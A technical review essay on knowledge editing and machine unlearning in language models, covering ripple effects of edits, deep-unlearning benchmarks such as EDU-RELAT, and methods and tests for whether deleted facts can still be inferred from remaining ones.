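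The GradSim and CLaRE studies are correlational, but Park and colleagues' work on their method, SUIT, is closer to an experiment. They suspected that a subject's key contains features that many subjects share, such as being a proper noun, and that an edit spreads through these features. SUIT removes the shared part of the key before making the edit, and also limits the change to the value. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3, 74% of the answers that should have stayed the same did, compared with 31% for AlphaEdit, and the edits succeeded at least as often. Removing more of the shared part protected more of the other facts, which suggests that shared features caused much of the damage.

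Conversely, closely related facts can have quite different representations. Qin and colleagues edited facts in one language and asked about them in another. The two questions had the same meaning, but their gradients were almost unrelated, and the edits rarely carried over.

These results are evidence against strict atomic storage and against the idea that links between facts inside a network follow logical inference. They fit entanglement best. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly attributes side effects mainly to correlations between internal representations, and argues that models distribute knowledge differently from how people understand it.

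### Are the editing methods to blame?

Poor results after an edit may reflect the editing method more than how the model organises its knowledge. Ye and colleagues point out that an edit specifies the answer to only one question. Many settings of the weights would produce that answer but differ in their answers to other questions, so the method largely determines what happens to related facts. For example, MEMIT is meant to change one relation of a subject, but a rule that gives the new object whenever the subject appears would satisfy the edit equally well.

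Ye and colleagues also argue that the usual tests fail to show what edited models can do, because they require a model to complete a sentence without first writing out any steps. When the researchers applied classic editing methods to recent chat models and asked them complex questions in ordinary conversation, the models often used the edited facts correctly, and more capable models did better.

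This is good evidence that low scores partly reflect models' trouble combining facts without writing out the steps, but it does not show that the edits changed any related facts in the weights. To name the prime minister's spouse, a chatbot can write "The prime minister is Rishi Sunak" and then recall whom he married, so only the first fact needs to have been changed. Written reasoning also cannot restore facts that the edit damaged.

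The failures also occur without specialised editing methods. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training on the new fact taught the model to repeat it but not to use it, and Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuned models could not reverse what they had learned. The objection that the editing method is to blame is stronger for side effects, since SUIT avoided much of the damage in the same model. But the similarities that GradSim and CLaRE measure exist before any edit, so the editing method affects how much harm they do but does not create them.

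A fairer test would teach a model the new fact through many different texts, as pretraining does. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a way to do this. A language model writes academic papers, news articles and textbooks that treat a false fact as true, and the researchers fine-tune the model being tested on these texts. But the texts may also state some of the fact's consequences, so the model could learn those directly instead of inferring them.

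## Deleting a fact that logical rules can restore

Tests of knowledge editing change a fact and check what follows from it. Wang and colleagues point out that deletion raises the reverse question of which other facts imply the deleted one. Suppose a model forgets that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but still names Xavier Ross as her husband and as Wyatt's father. The deletion is superficial because the forgotten fact can be inferred from the other two, so deep unlearning requires removing at least one of them as well. Wu, Yadav and colleagues worked out which facts must be removed in such cases and measured how close common unlearning methods come to removing them.

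### How unlearning methods work

The surest way to make a model forget a text is to retrain it from scratch without that text. This is too expensive for a large model, so engineers try to adjust the existing model to behave as the retrained one would. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) define the goal of unlearning this way in *Negative Preference Optimization*. A model that meets this goal may still be able to infer the deleted fact, because a model retrained without the sentence about Camila's child would still learn who her husband and Wyatt's father are.

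Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs ordinary training in reverse on the facts to forget. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, the method minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

averaged over those facts. The logarithm has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing hard even after the model has lost the fact. Zhang and colleagues found that this soon ruins the rest of the model, which starts to write gibberish.

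Their own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adds a brake. It compares the current probability of the answer with its probability in the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting Wu, Yadav and colleagues used, the factor is still 0.77 when the answer is a hundred times less probable than at the start, and 0.18 when it is ten billion times less probable. The factor shrinks slowly, but it makes a large difference. On TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, removing 10% of the training data was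 difficult with older methods, while versions of NPO achieved reasonable results when removing 50%.

Two other methods start by training a copy of the model on the target fact until it overfits, meaning that it has learned the fact far too strongly. The task vector method subtracts the resulting change from the original weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta_{\text{original}}).$$

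"Who's Harry Potter" leaves the original model's weights unchanged. It compares the model's next-word probabilities with those of an overfitted copy and lowers the probability of any word that has a higher probability in the copy.

### Which facts have to go

The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ contains everything that the rules $R$ can derive from the facts $K$. Removing a set of facts $U$ deeply unlearns the target $k$ if

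$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

Removing every fact in the model would satisfy this condition, so Wu, Yadav and colleagues look for minimal deep unlearning sets. A set is minimal if removing all of it satisfies the condition but removing only part of it does not. One target fact can have several minimal sets of different sizes.

With only the three facts about Camila's family, there are two minimal sets of facts to delete. Each contains the target and one supporting fact, either that Camila's husband is Xavier or that Wyatt's father is Xavier. Deleting either supporting fact is enough to block the deduction, and there is no logical reason to prefer one over the other.

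Let $D$ be the set of facts that a method actually removes, intentionally or not, and let $\mathcal{M}_k$ be the collection of minimal sets for the target. Recall measures how much of a minimal set the method removed, using whichever set gives the best score:

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U \in \mathcal{M}_k} \frac{|D \cap U|}{|U|}.$$

Accuracy is the share of the other facts that survive. If $U^*$ is the minimal set that gave the best recall, then

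$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{|K \setminus (D \cup U^*)|}{|K \setminus U^*|}.$$

Deleting only the target gives a recall of 1/2, and deleting the target and one of the two supporting facts gives a recall of 1. Deleting all three facts also gives a recall of 1, but accuracy drops to zero because it removes the one fact that could have been kept.

If the model also holds the fact that Wyatt's mother is Camila, that fact must be deleted too, because it restores the target in one step without using either fact about Xavier. Each of the two minimal sets then contains three facts: the target, the fact about Wyatt's mother, and one of the two facts about Xavier.

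| Facts deleted | Recall with three facts | Recall with four facts |
|---|---|---|
| Camila's child | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Camila's child, her husband | 1 | 2/3 |
| Camila's child, her husband, Wyatt's father | 1 | 2/3 |
| Camila's child, her husband, Wyatt's mother | – | 1 |

In the third row, the method has deleted three of the four facts, and the target is still deducible from the fourth. The target remains deducible whenever recall is below 1, because a deletion that blocks every deduction of it must contain a whole minimal set, which makes recall 1. A recall of 0.9 therefore means that the method has removed most of the facts it needed to remove, but anyone with the rules can still deduce the target.

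### Finding the minimal sets

Listing every minimal set quickly becomes impractical. If ten separate pairs of facts each imply the target, a minimal set has to break all ten, with two ways to break each, which gives 1,024 sets. Wu, Yadav and colleagues therefore collect a sample of them:

1. Compute the deductive closure and put the target on a removal list.
2. Find every way in which a rule could produce a fact on the list from other facts in the closure. If none of the premises is on the list, add one of them at random. Repeat this for the added facts, since other facts may imply them too.
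3. Keep only the listed facts that the model actually holds. The others were conclusions, and nobody can delete a fact that isn't there.
4. Try putting the remaining facts back one at a time. If the target stays out of reach without a fact's removal, take that fact off the list.
5. Start again with different random choices, and collect the different sets that result.

The second step guarantees that the target can no longer be deduced, and the fourth makes the set of deleted facts minimal. Checking these facts one at a time is enough, because restoring more facts can never undo a deduction.

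This search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the possible targets in their data, but it may still miss some. Recall takes the best score over all minimal sets, so a missing set can lower a method's measured recall but not raise it.

### A test with 100 invented people

EDU-RELAT, the benchmark built on these definitions, describes 100 invented people. It contains 400 facts about family relationships, 300 biographical facts (a birth year, a birthplace and a job for each person) and 48 rules for deducing one family relationship from others. The researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions and answers about these facts until the models memorised them.

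They then chose five facts for each of 11 family relationships and tried to delete these 55 targets one at a time, starting from the fully trained model each time. They ran each method at several strengths, for example by varying the number of gradient-ascent steps, and checked which facts the model had lost. The table shows the average accuracy once recall had reached at least 0.8:

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
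|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

Even the best combination, gradient ascent on Llama 2, destroyed 23% of the facts it should have kept. That is a large loss for one deletion, and a company would usually have many to make. When the researchers limited the damage to 20%, gradient ascent reached an average recall of 0.75 on Llama 2 and 0.73 on Llama 3, so many of the targets must still have been deducible. Superficial unlearning, which removes only the target itself, was much easier, and gradient ascent could do it without a significant loss of other facts.

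The table uses a somewhat lenient standard, because a target can still be deducible at a recall of 0.8, which leaves one fact in a minimal set of five. Wu, Yadav and colleagues note that deleting a single fact in EDU-RELAT can require removing more than ten facts. However, their conclusion that no method succeeds "even for just a single fact" rests on averages over 55 targets, and a method could have succeeded on some of them.

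"Who's Harry Potter" failed because it is designed to lower the probability only of words that the overfitted copy favours. Increasing its strength, $\alpha$, therefore changes nothing beyond a certain point, and the researchers saw no further gain in recall even when they set $\alpha$ to 100 million.

### Why the supporting facts disappear at all

These methods receive only the target fact, not the rules or the supporting facts, so anything else they remove is a side effect. The high recall is surprising at first. If gradient ascent destroyed other facts at random, a model that lost 23% of its unrelated facts would lose about the same share of the supporting ones. Choosing the best of several minimal sets raises recall somewhat, but the damage also seems to be concentrated near the target.

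Wu, Yadav and colleagues suggest that larger models do better because they have a better inherent understanding of how facts are correlated. Their results also allow a simpler explanation, that supporting facts may disappear because they resemble the target. Like the target, they are family facts, and they often name the same people. At a recall of at least 0.8, gradient ascent left the two Llama models with more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts outside the minimal set. In the editing experiments, damage also spread between similar representations, whether or not the facts were logically related.

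One could distinguish the two explanations by comparing family facts that support the target with family facts that involve the same people but don't support it. The comparison between model sizes is also weak evidence, because it uses four models that differ in much more than size.

None of the four methods included training on facts the model should keep, which is a common way to reduce damage to other knowledge. Adding this training might improve accuracy, but it could also make deep unlearning harder. For example, if the facts to keep include Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, the training would preserve the facts from which someone can deduce who her child is.

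### Facts taught one at a time

In EDU-RELAT, the model learns each fact from its own question and answer, whereas a biography in pretraining text may give a person's parents, job and children in one paragraph. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) tested whether this difference matters. The researchers used Eval-DU, a later version of the benchmark with 862 facts about 100 people, and removed 100 random facts with gradient ascent or task vectors.

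The researchers score a method by comparing how fast a model loses the facts it should forget with how fast it loses the rest. A score of 0.5 means both disappear at the same rate, and a higher score means the method is more selective. When each fact had its own sentence in three wordings, scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 across three models. When short biographies mixed many facts together, they ranged from 0.45 to 0.61. Unlearning was easier when a biography simply joined separate sentences about each fact than when it flowed, and it was also easier when the researchers wanted to remove everything about a person.

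Training models on several wordings of the same fact usually helped. In 44 of 48 comparisons that used unfamiliar phrasing, models trained on three wordings did at least as well as models trained on one.

This suggests that deleting one fact from a pretrained model could damage neighbouring facts even more than it did in EDU-RELAT, though famous facts also appear in many wordings, which should limit the damage. The effect on deep unlearning is harder to predict. If a biography mentions Camila's husband and child together, deleting one fact might also delete the other. That would raise recall, but the model might lose her job and birthplace too. The study measured only whether models lost the chosen facts, not whether anyone could deduce them from the remaining ones.

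### Inferences that the rules leave out

The 48 rules are certain by definition, so it is possible to compute exactly what follows from the surviving facts. For the same reason, the test leaves out inferences that are only probable, and EDU-RELAT contains many of these. To make the invented families realistic, its creators gave people their father's surname, usually a parent's birthplace, and a birth year that depends on their mother's.

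Even if a method removes a complete minimal set, and so scores a recall of 1, someone who sees the name Wyatt Ross can still guess that his father is a Ross and check which men with that surname are the right age and come from the right state. Deep unlearning therefore protects a fact only against inference by the listed rules. Wei and colleagues, who study real-world facts, and Wang and colleagues, who study facts from the Harry Potter novels, allow for uncertain inference instead of using a fixed list of rules.

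### What the surviving facts imply, and what a model can do with them

EDU-RELAT tests whether the facts that remain after deletion imply the deleted fact. The researchers apply the rules themselves, so the model never has to make the deduction. This is mostly the right test for privacy, since an outsider could apply the rules too.

The reversal curse may, however, make the supporting facts harder to extract than the computation suggests. An adversary looking for Camila's child can ask who her husband is and learn that he is Xavier. But asking who Xavier's children are may fail if the model has learned only the sentence about Wyatt's father. The adversary would then need to suspect Wyatt already, or go through a list of names, asking who each person's father is.

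A test can also make the opposite error and count a fact as deleted when it is only hard to reach. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues found in *Leak@k* that almost all existing unlearning methods look successful when a test takes only the model's most probable answer, but that the supposedly deleted information reliably returns when the model samples its answers at random. A test that makes this error will overestimate recall, and will also underestimate accuracy if it misses other facts in the same way.

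Asking the model itself is a different kind of test. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, applied six unlearning methods to three newer models and then asked indirect questions of six logical forms, based on real facts and on the Harry Potter books. For example, they might delete the fact that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France and ask on which continent he held citizenship. Their score is the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses. The table gives the scores for direct questions and three of the indirect forms:

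| Model and method | Direct question | Chain of two facts | Reasoning back from a false consequence | Elimination of alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent | 72% | 83% | 89% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | 72% | 61% | 27% | 31% |
| Qwen3 14B, gradient ascent | 29% | 24% | 84% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B, NPO | 28% | 25% | 52% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B, gradient ascent | 18% | 34% | 56% | 18% |
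| Qwen3 32B, NPO | 59% | 66% | 42% | 16% |

Accuracy often fell least on questions that work by elimination. This may be partly because these questions rule out some answers, so a model needs less knowledge to do well. Some scores for other methods were negative. Llama's accuracy at applying a general rule to a particular case rose by 55% after one method that changes the model's attention, so these scores depend on more than whether the model has lost a fact.

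The deleted fact also has a different role here. Louis Joseph's citizenship is a premise for answering the question about the continent, whereas the fact about Camila's child is a conclusion that follows from other facts. A model that still answers "Europe" may have kept some access to the fact about France, or may link Louis Joseph with Europe directly. Either way, it hasn't deduced a deleted fact from its supporting facts. To test for such deduction with EDU-RELAT, researchers could delete the fact about Camila's child, confirm that the model can still identify her husband and Wyatt's father, and then ask whether Wyatt is her child, with and without chain of thought.

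## Deleting real-world facts and searching for ways to infer them

In EDU-RELAT, 48 rules determine what the remaining facts imply, but no such list exists for real-world facts. If a model forgets that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, someone might still infer this from many combinations of other facts, though most combinations would only make it likely. Researchers therefore have to search the model for supporting facts and then judge how strongly those facts support the deleted one.

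### How sure a model is of a fact

Wei and colleagues represent what a model knows as a confidence-aware knowledge graph, in which each triple has a number that shows how sure the model is of it. To obtain the number, they ask the model whether a relation holds between two entities and let it choose between "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They then calculate the entropy of the three probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

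Entropy is low when one answer has nearly all the probability. A model that gives "Yes" 90% and the other two answers 5% each has an entropy of 0.57 bits, and an even split between "Yes" and "No" gives 1 bit. A fact enters the graph if "Yes" is the most probable answer and the entropy is at most 1 bit.

The raw probabilities can be misleading. Llama 3 8B was far too underconfident, with an average gap of 47.5 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Wei and colleagues rescaled the probabilities, which reduced the gap to 3.1 points for Llama 3 8B and from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Qwen2.5 7B.

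The 1-bit limit is lenient because it can allow a fact to which the model gives a probability of only 50%. If the errors were independent, a chain of three such facts would be correct one time in eight.

### Searching for support and judging it

The search also needs candidates, because a model has no list of its entities. Wei and colleagues took them from YAGO3-10, a public knowledge graph of over a million triples that draws partly on Wikidata. They chose 200 target facts that each model knew, ran an unlearning method, and then searched as follows:

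1. Take the entities within three links of the target's subject in YAGO3-10, and ask the model about possible relations between the subject and each of them.
2. Repeat this from every entity that the model linked to the subject.
3. Ask the model whether any of the entities found so far are linked to the target's object.
4. Keep only the facts that lie on a path of at most three links from subject to object.

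The result is the target's supporting subgraph. A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, is then given the facts and their entropies and rates from 0 to 5 how confidently one can infer the target from them. If the rating is 5 before deletion and 3 afterwards, the deletion scores (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also calculated a score by giving o4-mini only the target fact and its entropy.

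They tested five unlearning methods on both models. They ran each method both by changing all the weights and by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The training text presented the targets either as sentences or as questions. In all 40 combinations, the score was lower when the judge was given the supporting subgraph. The table shows a few examples. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the targets with ordinary training on other facts.

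| Model, method and training text | Score, target alone | Score, supporting subgraph | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, gradient ascent, questions | 0.796 | 0.622 | 26% |
| Llama 3, NPO with LoRA, questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 94% |
| Llama 3, NPO with LoRA, sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, gradient ascent, questions | 0.890 | 0.816 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5, NegGrad+, sentences | 0.702 | 0.534 | 85% |

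Wei and colleagues emphasise the relative fall in scores, which was at least 20% in 33 of the 40 combinations. This makes the effect look larger than it is, because many of the scores were already close to zero. The average absolute fall was about 0.09 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

The more basic problem was that most of the deletions barely worked. When the training text used sentences, the score for the target alone stayed below 0.4 in 17 of 20 combinations, so the judge could recover the target without supporting facts. Among the combinations that left at least 80% of nearby answers unchanged, the best score with the supporting subgraph was 0.585.

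### What counts as a supporting fact

Deleting the fact about Brookfield Place, for example, raised the model's entropy for it from 0.252 to 1.127 bits, so the fact dropped out of the graph. But the judge could still infer it from two facts that remained in the model. One linked B+H Architects to a company called Brookfield Office Properties (0.512 bits), and the other was that this company owns Brookfield Place (0.441 bits).

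The example also shows why it matters to include facts the model is less sure of. Deletion had increased the model's uncertainty about both supporting facts, which started at 0.134 and 0.110 bits. With a limit of 0.4 bits instead of 1, both would have disappeared from the graph, and the deletion would have looked complete. When Wei and colleagues varied the limit for all targets, unlearning also appeared more successful with stricter limits.

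Some of the other examples hardly involve inference. In one, deletion removed the fact that Alexander Morten played for the football club Wanderers F.C. but left the fact that he "works at" Wanderers F.C. The second fact is a rewording of the first, and it survived because the deletion covered only one wording. Two of the five cases that Wei and colleagues describe are of this kind, and the average scores combine them with cases where the deleted fact has to be inferred from a chain of other facts.

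Some of the supporting "facts" are also false. For the target that Mooresville, North Carolina, is in Iredell County, the search found a chain in which Mooresville is in Mecklenburg County, Mecklenburg County is in Pineville, and Pineville is in Iredell County. The conclusion is true, but all three links are false (Pineville is a town in Mecklenburg County). Wei and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extracted facts may be inaccurate, and they tell the judge to treat all of them as true.

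If a model readily accepts claims that one place is in another, the search may find chains to false conclusions as easily as to true ones. An adversary who finds equally good support for placing a town in five different counties can't tell which one is right. A useful control would be to search for support for false targets, such as Mooresville being in the wrong county, and measure how often the judge accepts them.

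### Can the judge be trusted?

A judge that has already learned the target might rate it as inferable regardless of which facts it receives. Its ratings would then barely fall after deletion, and unlearning would look worse than it was. Wei and colleagues instructed the judge to use only the supplied facts. They read its reasoning for 50 targets and found no outside knowledge.

This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influenced its rating. The reasoning also contains small mistakes. In one published example, the judge concludes that Emad Hamdy was born in Sohag because he was born in Sohag Governorate, which is "located in the city Sohag". Sohag is not described as a city in either of the two facts the judge relied on, and a governorate is not normally inside a city.

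General knowledge of this kind does less harm than knowledge of the target, since a real adversary would have it too. Replacing all the names with codes would be a stricter test, because the judge could not use stored facts about whom Ptolemy VIII married to answer a question about "Person 12".

Wei and colleagues also compared the judge with people. They hid random parts of the 50 subgraphs to vary how much support was left, then collected three ratings from the judge and three from PhD students. The judge's average ratings correlated strongly with the students'. When they disagreed, either could be wrong. One person rated a target 0 even though it was among the 47 listed facts, while the judge sometimes overlooked chains of several steps. The judge rated the Mooresville target 1, while the human rating was 4. The judge was arguably right to be sceptical in this case, although it had examined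 a different chain.

### Finding paths without a reference graph

Wei and colleagues measured how much deleted knowledge could still be inferred from related facts, but did not try to prevent it. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed DUMIC, a method that looks for the paths supporting such an inference before deletion and removes enough facts to break them. Unlike Wei and colleagues' search, DUMIC gets its candidates from the model itself.

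To find paths from Ron to Ginny, the program prompts the model for facts about Ron and collects every entity in the answer. It also uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates hidden states into words, to find entities that the model represents internally but does not mention. The program then queries the model about whether and how each candidate is related to Ron. It repeats the process from the related candidates, and at the last step it queries the model directly about a link to Ginny.

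The search took 80 seconds per target on Qwen3.5 27B and 158 seconds on Gemma 4 31B. Wang and colleagues applied it to 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels for each model.

| | Qwen3.5, answers only | Qwen3.5, with hidden states | Gemma 4, answers only | Gemma 4, with hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths found | 2,407 | 3,343 | 1,018 | 2,632 |
| Paths left after checking | 2,218 | 2,618 | 828 | 1,376 |
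| Targets with at least one path | 91% | 96% | 76% | 93% |

The check first uses a language model to decide whether the facts on a path together support the target. This step should remove the path from Ron to Ginny through Harry. The program then tests whether the original model knows each fact, using multiple-choice questions with "Unknown" as a fifth option.

Paths that the program found only by using hidden states were less reliable. Hidden states added 936 paths for Qwen and 1,614 for Gemma, but these gains fell to 400 and 548 after checking. A word can be active in a hidden state for many reasons, and most of them apparently do not involve a supporting fact.

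The hidden states also only suggest which questions to ask. The program still has to ask the model about each relation, so questions alone could reveal the same facts. Someone who has read the novels would think of asking about Ron's parents anyway, but the suggestions might be more valuable for a person the adversary knows little about.

Both searches are given the target fact, an advantage many adversaries lack. Their last step checks whether some entity is linked to the target's object, so they can confirm that Ron and Ginny are siblings but are not designed to discover who Ron's siblings are.

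### Choosing which facts to delete

Deleting every supporting fact would break all the paths but would also remove a lot of harmless knowledge. DUMIC instead looks for a minimum cut, the cheapest set of facts whose removal leaves no path from subject to object. The cost of a fact $t$ is the model's confidence in it, $c(t)$, so the method prefers to delete facts of which the model is less sure:

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} c(t),$$

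where $C$ ranges over all the sets that break every path. Suppose the search has found three paths from Ron to Ginny, with these confidences:

| Path | Facts and confidences |
|---|---|
| Through Arthur | Arthur is Ron's father (0.9); Arthur is Ginny's father (0.8) |
| Through Molly | Molly is Ron's mother (0.95); Molly is Ginny's mother (0.7) |
| Through Fred | Fred is Ron's brother (0.6); Arthur is Fred's father (0.9); Arthur is Ginny's father (0.8) |

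Deleting the facts that Arthur is Ginny's father and that Molly is Ginny's mother breaks all three paths with the minimum total weight, 1.5. Two deletions are enough because the fact about Arthur lies on two of the paths. The model would keep the other four of the six supporting facts but lose both facts about Ginny's parents. Deleting the least certain fact on each path would remove three facts, with a total weight of 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1.

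The cut treats each path as sufficient on its own, but some inferences need several paths together. For example, inferring that Ron and Ginny are full siblings requires knowing both parents, so deleting the facts about either parent would prevent that inference. In such cases, the cut may delete more than necessary.

The cuts in the experiment were small. The 100 targets required 136 additional deletions on Qwen and 132 on Gemma, while deleting every supporting fact the search had found would have required 516 and 539.

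### How well the cut works

To measure the result, Wang and colleagues used a separate set of paths. They had language models extract 4,122 triples from the seven novels, and searched this graph for paths whose facts the original model knew. The confidence of a path is that of its least certain fact. If the model still answers questions about all the facts on a path correctly after deletion, the path's score is the relative fall in confidence:

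$$s = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}.$$

A path whose confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4 scores 0.5. If the model gets any fact on the path wrong or answers "Unknown", the path counts as broken and scores 1. The final score averages over the paths for each target, then over the targets. It has the same name as Wei and colleagues' score, but the two are not comparable because this one doesn't use a judge.

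The table compares three settings. Each cell shows the path score and then the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same. In two rows, the model was also trained on facts it should keep.

| Model and method | Targets only | Targets and minimum cut | Targets and all supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, gradient ascent | 0.799; 88.5% | 0.926; 74.5% | 0.963; 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5, NPO with facts to keep | 0.555; 94.8% | 0.883; 89.1% | 0.947; 61.3% |
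| Gemma 4, gradient ascent | 0.552; 88.8% | 0.690; 90.5% | 1.000; 0% |
| Gemma 4, NPO with facts to keep | 0.387; 92.6% | 0.583; 84.4% | 0.999; 19.6% |

Gemma's perfect score is meaningless because the model was failing at everything, including the questions about supporting facts. Its answers to all the nearby questions changed, and its score on a general reasoning test fell to zero.

The minimum cut looks like the best compromise, especially for NPO on Qwen, but part of the improvement comes from more training. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the target-only training set on Qwen to 236 examples, the same number used with the cut, gradient ascent's score rose from 0.799 to 0.871, compared with 0.926 for the cut. Across five methods, the larger set accounted for between a third and three quarters of the gain. With equal training, the cut still scored higher every time, by 0.033 to 0.167,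 but it changed more of the nearby answers.

The average score can be high even when targets can still be inferred. Qwen's targets had about 32 paths each, and a target with 32 paths scores 0.94 if 30 are broken and two remain intact. Anyone who found one of those two paths could infer the target as easily as before. Wang and colleagues' definition of deep unlearning requires every path to be weak, so the share of targets that meet this condition would be more informative than the average.

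The score also depends only on the supporting facts. It does not measure whether the model still states the target or whether anyone can infer it after deletion. An adversary might infer the target by a route outside the graph, for instance by noticing that Ron and Ginny have the same surname. A path can also count as broken when it isn't, because a model that fails a multiple-choice question may still give the fact in answer to an open-ended one.

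### Why deleting the target weakened its support

Gradient ascent on the targets alone already scored 0.80 on Qwen. It was not meant to affect the supporting facts, so the deletion must have spread to them. General damage does not explain this, because only 11.5% of nearby answers changed. If supporting facts had failed independently at that rate, only about 31% of three-fact paths would have broken.

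One reason may be the choice of targets. Wang and colleagues took the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths, which probably come from the same densely connected families and friendships. If so, the targets are likely to support each other. For example, if one target is that Ron and Ginny are siblings and another is that Fred and Ginny are siblings, deleting the first also breaks a path to the second. Some of the apparent spread would then come from deleting the targets directly.

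Similar representations could explain the rest, as they did for many side effects of knowledge editing, so the result does not show that the network's links follow inference.

The spread also depends heavily on how the weights are changed. With LoRA, gradient ascent on Qwen's targets scored 0.109 instead of 0.799. Three of the other four methods had negative scores, as low as −0.643, so on balance the model became more confident of the supporting facts. The minimum cut raised the gradient-ascent score to 0.789. Both experiments used the same model and targets, so the spread cannot be a fixed property of how Qwen stores these facts. LoRA may have deleted less overall, and the path score doesn't show whether it did, because it leaves out the targets.

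Choosing the best-connected facts probably also made the results look better than they would for ordinary facts. On Qwen, the average score with the minimum cut fell from 0.99 for the 50 targets with the most paths to 0.92 for the top 100 and 0.73 for the top 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search found a smaller share of the paths for the additional targets. Deleting more facts at once may also be harder.

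Harry Potter is also an unusual subject because so many texts discuss it. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) compared four unlearning methods and found that popular entities are harder to remove from larger models, and that removing them often damages related knowledge. Rare facts were much easier to remove without side effects. Most people who want their data removed are not famous, so their data may be easier to delete. It may also be easier to infer afterwards, because a deletion without side effects leaves the supporting facts in place.

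### Asking the model instead of a judge

Other tests skip the search and ask the unlearned model indirect questions. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) deleted Wikidata facts from Llama 3 8B using only direct questions, then tested the model with questions it had not seen during deletion. Their score is close to 0 for an intact model and 1 for complete forgetting. The deletion method NPO scored 0.635 on direct questions and 0.595 on reworded ones, but 0.406 on questions that join several facts and only 0.209 on reversed questions. The weak effect on reversed questions fits the evidence from the reversal curse that a model may store the two directions of a fact separately.

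Dahal and colleagues' own method, NEDS, scored 1.000 on direct, reworded and multi-fact questions, and 0.725 on reversed ones. It combines NPO with training on ten neighbouring facts per target, so that the model keeps them. These facts may include premises that support the target, so even if the model failed every multi-fact question, an outsider could still get all the premises from it. Showing that NEDS prevents inference as well as recall would require a test like Wei and colleagues'.

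The outcome of such tests can depend more on the form of the question than on the deletion method. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, the method PALU removed 80% of Qwen3 14B's accuracy on direct questions but none on questions that require reasoning back from a false consequence. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method RMU removed only 22% of accuracy on direct questions but 82% on questions that used another name for the subject.

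Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, use the term "implicit knowledge" for what a model should forget along with a target. (They are a different group from the one that developed the minimum cut.) If the target is that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, implicit knowledge includes four kinds of question:

- the same question in other words;
- a question that calls Charles by another name, "Charles Philip Arthur George";
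- the reversed question, "Who is the father of Prince William?";
- a question that builds on the target, "When is Prince Charles's son's birthday?"

They tested 15 unlearning methods on models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and found that the models could still recall paraphrased answers. An earlier version of the paper (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results for LLaMA2 7B. The table shows F1 scores, where lower scores mean more forgetting. The first row shows a model fine-tuned only on the facts to keep, which is the standard unlearning should reach.

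| | Reversed | Other name | Building on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fine-tuned on the targets | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| Gradient ascent | 83% | 92% | 98% |
| NPO | 84% | 92% | 99% |
| An instruction in the prompt to forget | 85% | 64% | 80% |
| PERMU | 75% | 87% | 84% |

The nearly perfect scores on the birthday questions are surprising, because these questions require two hops and small models tested elsewhere fail many two-hop questions even when no facts have been deleted. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the data set before deletion, which may have included training on the two-hop questions. If so, the model had memorised William's birthday as an answer about "Charles's son" and did not need the deleted fact. The scores would then show that deletion misses separately stored answers, which is a weakness, but not that it fails to stop inference.

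PERMU, the researchers' own method, tries to make the model behave as if it didn't recognise the subject. It adds random noise to the embedding of "Prince Charles" and records which words the model then predicts. Without a recognisable subject, these are mostly words that fit the grammar. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the model's original prediction and $p(y \mid x')$ the prediction with noise, PERMU trains the model towards

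$$p(y \mid x') - C\,p(y \mid x),$$

with $C = 0.1$. The subtraction lowers the probability of all the words the model associated with the answer, including paraphrases. PERMU did better than gradient ascent and NPO on all three kinds of question in the table, but remained far from the standard in the first row.

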